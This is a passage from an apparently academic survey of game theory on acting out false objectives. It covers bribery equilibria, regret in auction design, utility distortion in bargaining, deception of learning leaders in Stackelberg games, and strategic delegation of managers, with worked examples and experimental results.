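The equilibria also depend on which event triggers the payment. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) studies bribes to the people who maintain a blockchain. If the attacker pays everyone who follows its instructions, everyone accepting the bribe is an equilibrium, but everyone behaving honestly is not. If the attacker pays only when the attack succeeds, both are equilibria. A lone participant who accepts the bribe can't make the attack succeed, so the offer is worth nothing while the others stay honest. The P + ε promise instead pays when the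 attack fails, which is when a lone participant who switches would otherwise lose the reward.

Karakostas and colleagues find that confiscating the deposits of participants who break the rules can make honest behaviour an equilibrium even when an attacker pays them to obey it. Universal bribery can also remain an equilibrium, and the attacker can maintain it with smaller bribes if the attack lowers the price of the blockchain's token more, because the deposits at risk are held in that token.

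### Regret as a test of truthful reporting

Designers of auctions and other mechanisms use a related measure. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome, such as who wins an item and what they pay. It is *incentive compatible* if participants do best by reporting truthfully. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) defines an approximate version, *ε-incentive compatibility*, in which no participant can gain more than ε by reporting falsely.

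Suppose a bidder values a painting at 10 and faces one rival, who bids 6. If the winner pays its own bid, a truthful bid of 10 earns nothing, while a bid just above 6 earns almost 4. If the winner pays the rival's bid, the truthful bid already earns 4 and no other bid does better. The regret from bidding truthfully is about 4 under the first rule and zero under the second.

The literature calls this quantity regret, but it corresponds to private gain, which is how much more actual payoff the bidder would get from their best action than from truthful reporting, the expected action. Public regret is how much less announced payoff the bidder gets from the chosen action than from the action that maximizes it.

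Finding the best false report can be difficult. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reports that relative regret stays below 4% in an advertising auction, based on nine possible true values and a grid of alternative bids, but a better bid might lie between the grid points. Auctions with many items have too many possible bids to check them all. With 1,000 possible values for each of ten items, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports.

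Researchers who train neural networks to design such auctions therefore use a search algorithm that gradually improves a trial report. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the search can underestimate regret, because it may stop at a report that is better than similar reports but not the best overall. To measure how serious this is, *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) first finds the best lie about each item separately, then starts the search from these lies.

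For auctions with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, they compared the regret found by each system's original settings with what their own search found:

| System | Regret with original settings | Regret found by You and colleagues | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

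RegretFormer's regret was about 71 times the original figure. You et al. conclude that its higher revenue probably came from sacrificing incentive compatibility. Even a simple check is enough to show that ALGnet's original figure was too low. A bidder can always lie about just one item, and the best such lie gave a regret of 0.00217, so total regret can't be lower than that.

An incomplete search can only make regret look too small. An observer looking for a hidden motive can still use the figure as a lower bound. Someone who compared firm 1's output of 5/12 only with an output of 0.3 would find a regret of 0.038, and could correctly infer that the hidden reward was at least that much larger at 5/12 than at 0.3. But the error can mislead a designer who wants to show that bidders have no reason to lie, because a low figure may only mean that the search missed the most profitable lie.

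## Acting out a false objective to mislead others

A bidder can lie about the value of a painting just by writing down a different number. Other players, like Schelling's house seller, have to act according to the objective they announce, even when that means refusing an offer they would rather accept. Such a player gains if the others respond to its public payoff u in a way that suits its private payoff v, and loses whenever acting according to u requires a move that is poor under v.

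In the duopoly, an unverified claim to have the bonus contract achieved nothing, because firm 2 could ignore it. A false objective is more useful against someone who will act on it, which can happen when a rule turns reported payoffs into an outcome, or when an opponent learns payoffs from behaviour and trusts what it has learned.

### Dividing a dollar

Two players have to divide a dollar and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of their utilities. Suppose the first player's utility from a share x is x^a and the second player's utility from the remaining share y is y^b. The product is largest where a/x = b/(1 − x), so the first player gets

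x = a/(a + b)

The exponents describe attitudes to risk. A player with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral and values a coin toss for the whole dollar at 50 cents, while a player with an exponent of 1/2 values it at 25 cents. Nash's solution gives the more cautious player less, so if a = 1/2 and b = 1, the first player gets 1/3 of the dollar.

If an arbitrator applies this formula to whatever utilities the players report, the first player can claim that a = 1 and raise its share to 1/2. Whatever the exponent, a player prefers a larger guaranteed sum to a smaller one, so only choices that involve risk can reveal the lie. A suspicious arbitrator might offer the player a choice between 40 cents and a coin toss for the dollar, and the player would have to choose the toss to keep up the pretence.

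As with the secret contracts, a change of scale alone has no effect. Reporting 2x instead of x doubles the product for every division, so the same division is still best.

The share a/(a + b) rises with a whatever b is, so if the arbitrator accepts only exponents up to 1, each player does best to claim 1. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved this for risk-averse utilities in general. Such utilities are *concave*, meaning that each extra cent adds less than the one before. The dominant strategy is to claim the least concave utility the rules allow, which for a single good is a straight line.

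With smooth utilities f and g, the reason lies in the condition for the maximum:

f′(x)/f(x) = g′(y)/g(y)

As x rises, the left side falls and the right side rises. For any concave f that starts at zero, the left side is at most 1/x, and it equals 1/x when f is a straight line. A straight line therefore makes the two sides meet at the largest possible x.

When both players claim to have linear utility, each gets half the dollar. This favours the more cautious player compared with honest reporting. In the example, the second player is already risk-neutral and cannot gain by lying, so its share drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If both had exponents of 1/2, both would lie and each would get half, the same as if both had been honest.

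### Claims to enjoy risk

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, questions the rule that players can claim only concave utilities. An arbitrator can insist on this, but in a negotiation without an arbitrator, a player willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming risk neutrality. Gómez therefore lets players claim to enjoy risk. If, under the claimed utilities, some gamble offers a pair of expected utilities that no certain division can match, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

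No claim is dominant any longer, and there are many equilibria. With each player's utility scaled from 0 to 1, Nash's solution gives each player at least half of its *claimed* maximum. A player can exploit this guarantee by claiming a utility that reaches one half only at a large share. In the example, suppose the second player claims y^1.94, which is about 1/2 when y is 0.7. The first player's best reply is to claim 1 − (1 − x)^1.94. The two claimed utilities then always add to 1, so their product is largest when both are 1/2, and the players split the dollar 30 to 70.

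The first player accepts this because it prefers a guaranteed 30 cents to the coin toss, which it values at 25 cents. Any division that both players truly like at least as much as the toss can be an equilibrium, which here means any share for the first player from 1/4 to 1/2. With concave claims, the first player always got 1/2, its best share in this range.

Timing now matters too, because a second player who can commit to a claim first can limit the first player to about 1/4. If both are too greedy, they can end up in an equilibrium where the coin decides, even though both would do better with the 30–70 split.

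### Several goods

With several goods, a player can also lie about which ones it prefers. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies a game in which two players report any increasing concave utilities, along with rules for breaking ties. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, some market outcomes based on the players' true utilities are equilibria of this game. In these outcomes, each player starts with half of every good and trades at prices that make their desired trades balance, with neither asking for more of a good than exists.

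Suppose the players share a divisible apple and a divisible orange. Whatever the prices, the first player would spend two thirds of its budget on apple, and the second would spend two thirds on orange. If the two fruits have equal prices, the first player gets 2/3 of the apple and 1/3 of the orange, and the second gets the rest. The players can reach this division if both claim to care only about the total amount of fruit. Each is then entitled to one unit of fruit, and the tie-breaking rule gives each the mixture it actually prefers.

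Neither player can do better with a different lie. The second player's claim guarantees it at least one unit of fruit, so the first player can get at most one unit, and the first player already has its favourite bundle of that size. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) uses the same observation, that against linear claims a player can reach only bundles it could have bought at the corresponding prices.

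Both players have lied, yet no other division would be better for both. The result is less reliable as a prediction, because Sobel also found equilibria with non-linear claims, and Gómez notes that nobody had described the full set of equilibria. Kıbrıs shows that if the players make linear claims, every equilibrium is a market outcome of this kind. With more than two players, the proof requires that everyone prefers having some of each good to having none of one. If the players bargain over a public good and this condition does not hold, the result can fail even with two players, and the outcome can be inefficient.

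### Exaggeration when a rule takes the average

Many organisations combine reports by averaging them. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study players who each report a number within fixed limits. The outcome is a weighted sum of the reports, and each player wants it to be as close as possible to its own target.

Suppose three reviewers score a paper from 0 to 10, and each wants the average to match their true opinion. Their opinions are 4, 6 and 9, so honest reports would average 6.33. In equilibrium, they report 0, 8 and 10, which average 6. The first reviewer would like a lower average and the third a higher one, but their reports are already at the ends of the scale. The middle reviewer gets the average they want, but only by reporting 8 instead of 6.

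Li and colleagues prove that if all the targets differ, at most one player reports anything other than an extreme. A player whose report is inside the limits could still move the outcome either way, so it must already have the outcome it wants. Two players with different targets cannot both have the outcome they want. Sometimes no player does, as with targets of 1, 2 and 9, where the reports are 0, 0 and 10 and the average is 3.33.

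If players know only their own targets, those with less influence exaggerate more. Except at the limits, a player with weight w changes its report by 1/w for each unit change in its target. With five equally weighted reviewers and opinions spread evenly from 0 to 10, anyone whose opinion is below 4 reports 0 and anyone whose opinion is above 6 reports 10. A reviewer with an opinion of 5.5 reports 7.5. A reader who knows the equilibrium can infer the 5.5 from the 7.5, but can infer from a report of 10 only that the reviewer's opinion is 6 or more. On average, four fifths of the reports are either 0 or 10.

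If the score is the median rather than the average, honest reporting is always a best response. With opinions of 4, 6 and 9, the median is 6, the same as the average of the exaggerated reports. With opinions of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, while the average of the exaggerated reports is 3.33. Li and colleagues list reasons why organisations keep the average anyway, including its simplicity and the wish to give outlying views some weight.

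### Misleading a leader who learns

A player can mislead an arbitrator with a single report, but must keep up the pretence for longer when the other side learns from its actions. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be mixed, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower plays a best response, choosing the one the leader prefers if there are several, and the leader makes the commitment that is best for it given how the follower will respond. This tie-breaking assumption is usually harmless, because a tiny change in the commitment can break the tie.

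To find its best commitment, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. If it infers them from the follower's responses to trial commitments, the follower can respond as if it had different payoffs. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out how much the follower can gain. The payoffs in one of their examples fit a shop that commits to charging the full price with probability x and otherwise gives its goods away. A buyer must accept or go elsewhere before learning which price it will face. In this table, the shop's payoff comes first:

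| | Buyer accepts | Buyer goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 1, 0 | 0, α |
| Free | 0, 1 | 0, α |

The buyer gets 1 − x on average by accepting and α by going elsewhere, so the buyer accepts as long as x is at most 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the shop's best commitment is x = 0.9, which gives the shop 0.9 and the buyer 0.1.

Now suppose the buyer acts as if α were 0.9, so it goes elsewhere whenever x is above 0.1. The shop learns to commit to x = 0.1. The buyer accepts and receives 0.9, while the shop gets 0.1, the reverse of their payoffs without the pretence.

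While the shop is learning, the buyer has to turn down good offers. At x = 0.5, it goes elsewhere and gets 0.1, when accepting would give it 0.5. An honest buyer would also get 0.1 in every round once the shop had learned the truth, so the pretence leaves the buyer better off if the game goes on long enough after the learning phase.

The buyer could pretend that α is 1, which would make x = 0 an equilibrium and give it a payoff of 1. But the shop would then expect to get nothing from any commitment, so it would have no reason to choose x = 0. Pretending that α is 0.99 is safer because the shop then strictly prefers x = 0.01, which gives the buyer 0.99.

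### Which outcomes a false payoff can produce

The leader's *maximin value*, M, is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. Birmpas and colleagues prove that, in any game with finitely many actions, the follower can use a false payoff function to make a given commitment and response a strong Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when that pair gives the leader an average payoff of at least M.

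One direction is simple. The leader can always commit to the strategy that guarantees M, so it will never settle for less.

For the other direction, suppose the follower wants the leader to choose the commitment x* and plans to respond with action j. The follower could threaten to answer any other commitment with the response that is worst for the leader. Other commitments would then give the leader at most M, so it would have no reason to leave x*. However, this threat might reveal that the follower is faking its objective. Expected payoffs change continuously with the leader's probabilities, so a follower with fixed payoffs cannot normally choose j at exactly one commitment and a different action at all the commitments around it.

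The follower therefore needs a payoff function that produces a suitable threat. In the simplest case, it pretends that its payoff from each action other than j is the negative of the leader's payoff. Let k be the most damaging of these actions at x*. The pretended payoff from j at a commitment x is then

−(leader's payoff from k at x) + r·[(leader's payoff from j at x*) − (leader's payoff from j at x)]

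where r is a positive constant. At x*, the bracket is zero and j ties for best. If the leader tries to get more from j than it would at x*, the bracket becomes negative and k looks better to the follower than j. The leader can never obtain more from j than the follower intends. When the other actions are damaging enough, they also hold the leader to that amount.

When the hostile actions are not damaging enough everywhere, the proof selects a subset of them and a value of r that together leave no profitable commitment. The whole calculation takes polynomial time, so finding the best lie is computationally easy.

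In the shop example, M is zero because the buyer can always go elsewhere. The buyer can therefore bring about any outcome in the table. With a target of x = 0.1 and r = 1, the formula makes accepting better than leaving by 0.1 − x, so the buyer behaves like one with α = 0.9.

The theorem allows for several equilibria, and the leader might choose one that the follower does not want. If the leader has a single best action against each of the follower's actions, the follower can prevent this, with an arbitrarily small loss in payoff, by choosing a false payoff function with only one equilibrium.

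### What the leader is willing to believe

Under the theorem, the follower can also pretend to have any payoff function. The duopoly shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose firm 1 chooses its output first, firm 2 responds, and neither has a secret contract. If firm 2 responds honestly with (1 − q1)/3, firm 1 produces 2/7 and firm 2 makes 0.0850.

Firm 2 might pretend to have a bonus of b per unit, which means responding with (1 + b − q1)/3. Firm 1 then cuts its output to (2 − b)/7, and firm 2's actual profit is

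(5 + 8b)(5 − 6b)/294

Acting out the half-unit bonus lowers firm 2's profit to 0.0612, because the firm has to produce far too much. Firm 2 does best by pretending to have a bonus of about 0.104, but this raises its profit only to 0.0868. It also lowers firm 1's profit from 0.0952 to 0.0856, a loss more than five times as large as firm 2's gain.

Firm 2 earns much more by acting out a more extreme objective. Suppose it behaves as if it cared above all about keeping firm 1 out of the market, producing 1 whenever firm 1 produces anything and 1/3 otherwise. Any output would then lose money for firm 1, so firm 1 produces nothing and firm 2 makes 0.1667. But if firm 1 produces anyway, firm 2 has to produce 1 and lose at least 0.5 in that round. Firm 1 must also find such an objective plausible. If firm 1 considers only ordinary bonus contracts, firm 2 can gain hardly anything.

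As in bargaining over the dollar, what a liar can get depends largely on the range of claims that the other side will accept. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how to compute the best false payoff when it has to stay close to the true one.

### A policy that anticipates imitation

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) considers a leader who knows the probability of each follower type on a finite list. A follower can imitate another type on the list but must do so consistently. The leader commits in advance to a *policy*, which specifies a strategy for each type the leader might identify and the response that the leader will induce from that type.

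In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Ranger | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then gets 0 from attacking either area. The poacher attacks area 1, and the ranger gets 1/2. Against a known type B, the ranger patrols each area half the time, the poacher again attacks area 1, and the ranger gets 0. If poachers were honest, the ranger's average payoff would be 1/4.

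But type A gains by imitating type B. The ranger then patrols each area half the time, and attacking area 1 gives type A a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The ranger now gets 0 from both types.

The ranger can prevent this with a small change. When it identifies a type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that type B attacks area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against type B from 0 to about −0.005, but a type A that imitates type B must now also attack area 2 and gets −1/3, so type A prefers to be honest. The ranger's average payoff is 1/4 − 1/400, so the loss from inducing honesty is only 1/400.

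The policy works because a poacher imitating type B has to act on type B's objective, and the ranger has made the required action unattractive. It would fail if the poacher could imitate type B until the ranger had decided which type it faced, and then attack area 1. Gan and colleagues list this possibility as an extension for future study.

A simpler defence is to ignore the follower's apparent type and use one strategy against every type. In the example, that gives the ranger a payoff of 0. More generally, the best policy that keeps followers honest never does worse than the best single strategy.

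The greater problem is computational. Finding the best policy is NP-hard. With n follower types, a fast method can guarantee 1/n of the best possible payoff, but no fast method can guarantee substantially more unless P = NP. A fast method can find the best policy if the leader may choose at random among several strategies and induced responses for each type, and considers only policies under which followers report their types honestly. The extra randomness can also raise the leader's payoff. In another poaching example, the ranger gets 2/3 with it and at most 1/3 without it.

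In simulations of random games, even a leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually got almost as much as with an honest one. The losses grew with the number of types, and they were clearer when the types differed in how much their interests conflicted with the leader's. The average loss was small partly because deception sometimes helps the leader.

Gan and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. An honest follower always informs, so the leader informs too and, with Osborne's numbers, each gets 1. If the follower acts as if it prefers mutual silence to informing alone, the leader can commit to silence and each gets 2. This assumes the leader commits to a single action. If the leader can randomise, it will exploit a follower who seems too fond of silence. With the payoffs in the example, the leader would inform half the time while the follower kept quiet, and the follower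 would average only 1, the same as if it were honest. The follower would do better by pretending to prefer silence only slightly. If it seemed to value mutual silence at 3.1, just above the 3 it gets from informing alone, the leader would have to keep quiet at least 10/11 of the time to keep the follower silent. The leader would then get about 2.09 and the follower about 1.82.

### Misleading players while they adjust

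Players who do not know their own payoff functions can still reach an equilibrium by experimenting. In the method studied in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024), each player varies its action slightly and regularly, at its own frequency. It observes how its payoff changes with these variations and gradually shifts its action in the direction that seems to increase its payoff.

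A deceiver who knows another player's frequency can interfere with this process by adding variations at that frequency to its own action. The victim's payoff then responds to both players' variations, but the victim attributes the whole effect to its own action. It therefore follows the slope of its actual payoff plus δ times the effect of the deceiver's action on that payoff, where δ measures the strength of the interference. Here the deceiver distorts the victim's objective rather than its own, adding a hidden part that does not serve the victim's true interest, much like the accountants' misreading of the subsidy rule.

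Tang and colleagues apply the method to two firms that set prices. Buyers purchase 100 units in total and prefer firm 1's product unless it costs much more. Each firm spends 30 to produce a unit. Firm 2 is the deceiver and adjusts δ until its profit reaches a target of 1,000.

| | Without deception | With deception |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| Firm 2's price | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| Firm 1's profit | 889 | 828 |
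| Firm 2's profit | 222 | 1,000 |

The interference makes firm 1 think that it loses fewer sales by raising its price than it really does. Firm 1 therefore charges too much, and firm 2 gains the buyers who leave. If firm 1 had known its actual payoff function, it could have made about 1,457 by charging 47.1 against firm 2's new price. Its profit falls by only 61, but its regret is 629 because firm 2's higher price also raises the profit that firm 1 could have made.

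Firm 2 can reach any positive profit target in this model, but only because buyers always purchase 100 units in total, however high the prices go. If buyers could stop buying, the gains from raising prices would be limited.

The deceiver must also know the pattern of the victim's variations, because the deception works only if the deceiver's added variations stay at least roughly in step with them. If the two are a quarter of a cycle out of step, the effect on the victim's estimate averages to zero. A player who keeps its pattern secret is therefore protected, and Tang and colleagues compare each player's frequency to an encryption key. Some payoff functions are immune even when the deceiver knows the pattern, but these are special cases.

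## Giving an agent an openly different objective

Schelling's royalty contract works only if the other side knows about it, unlike Tang and colleagues' deceiver, which succeeds only while its victim is unaware. Economists call the business version of such an open contract *strategic delegation*. An owner who wants profit hires a manager, pays the manager partly for something other than profit, and lets rivals see the contract.

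Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*) and Sklivas (1987) built closely related two-stage models of this idea. The owners first choose their managers' contracts at the same time. The managers then see each other's contracts and choose outputs or prices. To solve such a model, we start with the second stage and find what the managers will do under every pair of contracts, then work out which contract each owner prefers.

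### The bonus game between owners

Suppose each owner in the duopoly can pay its manager a visible bonus of s per unit of output. The bonus affects the manager's choice but need not cost the owner anything overall. Fershtman and Judd assume that competition among candidates holds a manager's total pay to what they could earn elsewhere, so the owner can cut the fixed salary by the bonus it expects to pay.

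Manager 1 maximises u1 + s1q1 and therefore produces (1 + s1 − q2)/3. Manager 2 does the same calculation with s2, and solving the two equations together gives

q1 = (2 + 3s1 − s2)/8

A higher bonus at firm 1 raises firm 1's output by three eighths of the increase and lowers firm 2's by one eighth. Owner 1's profit is

u1 = (2 + 3s1 − s2)(6 − 7s1 − 3s2)/128

This is highest when s1 = (2 − s2)/21. If owner 2 pays no bonus, owner 1's best bonus is 2/21. If both owners choose their best bonus, each pays 1/11.

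| | No bonuses | Only owner 1 pays a bonus (2/21) | Both owners pay a bonus (1/11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.273 |
| Firm 2's output | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.273 |
| Market price | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.455 |
| Owner 1's profit | 0.09375 | 0.09524 | 0.0868 |
| Owner 2's profit | 0.09375 | 0.0850 | 0.0868 |

When only owner 1 pays a bonus, firm 1 produces 2/7 and earns the same profit as if it chose its output before firm 2. If firm 2 had stayed at 1/4, the extra output would have cost owner 1 about 0.0019. But manager 2 sees the contract and cuts output by 1/84, which is worth 0.0034 to owner 1. Owner 1's net gain is 0.0015, or 1.6% of profit.

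If the bonus exceeds 4/21 per unit, owner 1 earns less than with no bonus. At Ahuja's rate of 1/2, its profit would be only 0.068. Ahuja's firm benefited from that rate because an outside buyer paid the bonus and the firm kept it.

When both owners pay bonuses, neither gets the advantage of moving first. Each firm produces 3/11, and each owner earns 7.4% less than if both managers had maximised profit. But if only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner would earn even less, 0.0854, because the rival's manager would produce more. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and buyers benefit from the lower price.

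Fershtman and Judd's contracts reward a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. If a unit costs c to produce, the manager behaves as if it cost αc, so a weight on revenue works like a cut in costs. With linear demand and identical, constant unit costs, the owners' equilibrium profits are 28% lower than if the managers had maximised profit. When the highest price any buyer would pay is more than six times the unit cost, α is negative and the owners penalise their managers for profit. If one firm has lower costs, the contracts also shift production towards that firm.

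The incentive to distort a manager's pay depends on how many rivals there are to influence. A monopolist has none. With n firms like those in the duopoly, the equilibrium bonus is

s = (n − 1)/(n² + 2n + 3)

This is 1/11 for two firms and 1/9 for three, but only 0.073 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. Fershtman and Judd prove that, in their own model, managers become profit maximisers as the number of firms grows, because no single firm can make the others cut back by much.

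### Orders that ignore the rival

An owner could also order the manager to produce a fixed amount. If manager 2 must produce 1/4 whatever happens, no bonus at firm 1 can make firm 2 cut back, so owner 1 does best by having its own manager produce 1/4 too. Fixed orders therefore restore the ordinary equilibrium. The bonus contracts also remain an equilibrium, but both owners earn less under them, so Fershtman and Judd doubt that owners would settle on them without uncertainty.

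They answer that owners write contracts before they know the state of demand or costs. A fixed order would prevent the manager from responding to conditions that only the manager sees. A contract based on profit and revenue leaves the manager free to adjust, but this freedom also lets a rival influence the manager.

Uncertainty about costs can make distortion less worthwhile, however. A manager who treats a unit cost of c as αc makes the largest error when costs are high, which is when overproduction is most harmful. In Fershtman and Judd's model, more variable costs therefore move α closer to 1. Distortion is greater when the two firms' costs rise and fall together, as they would if both bought the same raw material.

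### Why price competition reverses the bonus

Because prices are usually strategic complements, an owner can get its rival to charge more by making its own manager less eager to sell.

In the earlier price example, firm 1 sells 1 − r1 + r2/2 units when the firms charge r1 and r2, and neither firm has production costs. If both managers maximise profit, both charge 2/3 and each owner earns 0.4444. If owner 1 visibly charges its manager t for every unit sold, the manager's best price rises to (1 + t)/2 + r2/4, and firm 2 raises its price in response. Owner 1's best charge is t = 5/56, which leads to prices of 0.714 for firm 1 and 0.679 for firm 2. Owner 1's profit rises slightly, to 0.4464, while owner 2's rises to 0.4605 without any change to its manager's contract.

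If both owners impose such charges, the equilibrium charge is 1/11 per unit, which happens to equal the bonus in the quantity game. Both firms set a price of 8/11, and both owners earn 0.4628. Here the contracts help both owners at the buyers' expense. Fershtman and Judd conclude that their theory may apply better to price competition, since owners have no reason to get rid of the contracts.

How an owner distorts its manager's objective depends on how the rival reacts, so two firms may distort in opposite directions. Fershtman and Judd describe a market in which firm 1 sets a price while firm 2, for technical reasons, fixes its quantity. Owner 1 wants its manager to sell aggressively so that firm 2 produces less, while owner 2 may want its manager to hold back so that firm 1 keeps its price high.

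The final prices depend on which contracts are available. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let each owner put a weight on the rival firm's profit instead of on its own firm's sales. Their formulas give these results for the same two firms:

| | Managers choose prices | Managers choose quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Price if managers maximise their own firm's profit | 0.667 | 0.800 |
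| Weight the owner puts on the rival's profit | +1/3 | −1/5 |
| Price under these contracts | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Each owner's profit under these contracts | 0.469 | 0.469 |

Owners still distort incentives in opposite directions, making managers gentler under price competition and more aggressive under quantity competition, but both forms of competition lead to the same price. Miller and Pazgal show that this happens whenever owners can induce the same range of behaviour in both games. Fershtman and Judd had left out contracts based on a rival's profit because a firm knows its own accounts better than its rival's, and because such contracts might be illegal, since they so clearly help firms collude.

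### When the rival can't see the contract

All these gains come from the rival's reaction. If owner 1 paid the bonus of 2/21 secretly, manager 2 couldn't react to it, so owner 1 would have to take firm 2's output as given. For any fixed output of firm 2, owner 1 earns most when manager 1 maximises profit, so the best secret bonus is zero.

If manager 2 guessed that there was a bonus and cut output to 5/21, owner 1 could secretly cancel the bonus. Manager 1 would then produce 16/63 instead of 2/7, and firm 1's profit would rise from 0.0952 to 0.0967. Manager 2 can foresee this and so has no reason to cut output. In the only equilibrium, neither owner pays a bonus and each firm produces 1/4. Secrecy therefore protects the owners from their dilemma under quantity competition, but removes their gain from charges under price competition.

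A visible contract has the same weakness if the owner and manager can secretly rewrite it. Once manager 2 has read the contract and settled on 5/21, the owner and manager of firm 1 can replace the bonus with a plain reward for profit and share the extra 0.0015. A rival who expects this will ignore the published contract.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proves a general result about secret contracts. They can't serve as commitments, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, under two conditions that everyone must know to hold:

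- Some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard.
- Owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. An owner may then include terms solely to motivate the agent or share risk, and those terms can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, if a firm's costs are unpredictable and its manager dislikes risk, the owner may base pay on revenue to shield the manager from changes in cost. A rival who knows this can expect an aggressive manager without seeing the contract. Unlike the owners in the duopoly, this owner also has a reason to keep the bonus when rivals can't see it.

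Secret contracts can matter in another way when the players move one after the other. Suppose firm 1 chooses its output first and firm 2's owner wants to scare it out of the market. As in the earlier example of a false objective, the threat is to produce 1 if firm 1 produces anything. The owner would not carry out this threat itself, because doing so would lose at least 0.5, but a manager would if their pay depended on it. If firm 1 believes that the manager has such a contract, it stays out, and firm 2 makes 0.1667 instead of 0.0850. The manager then never has to carry out the threat, so it costs the owner nothing, and the owner gains nothing by secretly removing it.

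But Firm 1 could just as reasonably believe that the contract is harmless. Koçkesen and Ok (2004) address this problem by letting the owner choose whether to hire an agent at all. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, explains that in their framework choosing to delegate is a costly signal that reveals the contract.

Suppose that in the duopoly, hiring a manager visibly costs 0.05. If firm 2's owner could make 0.0850 without a manager, it would hire one only if it expected to make at least 0.1350 before the hiring cost. That is possible only if firm 1 produces no more than about 0.1. Firm 1 can therefore infer from the hiring alone that the contract probably punishes any larger output. But the threat still fails if firm 2's owner and manager can cancel the contract after firm 1 has produced. Hiring is also informative only if the owner had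 a real choice. Bloomfield doubts that the owners of the largest listed companies decide whether to employ executives for strategic reasons, so a rival can infer little from the presence of a chief executive.

### Owners and managers in the laboratory

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the quantity game with 72 students in Berlin. Each firm had one student as owner and another as manager. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. At the start of each of 15 "years", owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus equivalent to 12 per unit. Everyone saw these choices before the managers chose outputs of 16, 20, 24 or 28 from payoff tables.

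In theory, both owners should choose the bonus. An owner who does so alone should earn about 450 points instead of 400, because its manager produces 28 and the rival cuts back to 16. The students behaved differently:

| | Owners choosing the bonus | Average output of a manager without the bonus facing one with it | Average output of the manager with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 16 | 28 |
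| Same rival firm throughout, four output choices a year | 17.8% | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival firm each year, four output choices a year | 16.1% | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival firm each year, one output choice a year | 26.7% | 20.6 | 26.3 |

The managers without a bonus refused to give way. When owners faced the same rival throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus averaged only 293 points. Given how managers actually behaved, the plain profit contract was the better choice in every treatment, whatever the other owner did. Some owners seem to have learned this, since none in the second treatment chose the bonus in the last five years.

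Huck and colleagues attribute this to punishment by managers who dislike earning less than their rivals. Ordinary cooperation between owners explains it less well. Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments usually declines over time, which here would mean more use of the bonus, but its use declined in two treatments and showed no significant trend in the third. The theory is therefore wrong mainly about the second stage, where managers did not respond as the model assumes. Given how managers responded, the owners' first-stage choices were sensible.

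That experiment allowed only two contracts, and results with a wider choice are more favourable to the theory. In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) let principals choose any weight λ from 0 to 2. The agent's payoff was λ times its own principal's payoff plus 1 − λ times the other principal's. A weight of 1 gave the agent the same objective as its principal, while a higher weight also rewarded the agent for lowering the other principal's payoff. The 180 participants played in ten sessions, half with strategic substitutes, as in quantity competition, and half with strategic complements, as in price competition. Each principal's weight stayed in force for three rounds, and all four players saw both weights.

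| | Weight predicted by theory | Average weight chosen | Principal's payoff without delegation, in theory | Principal's payoff with delegation, in theory | Principal's actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1.4 | 1.382 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Complements | 0.6 | 1.186 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, the average weight was almost exactly as predicted, and the principals were worse off than if nobody had delegated. Individual choices varied widely, and the most common was 2, which made the agent's objective the difference between the two principals' payoffs. Potters and Yang calculate that the best weight for substitutes, given how agents actually responded, would have been 1.162, so the principals distorted their agents' objectives more than was profitable. Agents in a weak position punished aggressive rivals here too, but not enough to make aggressive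 contracts a clear mistake.

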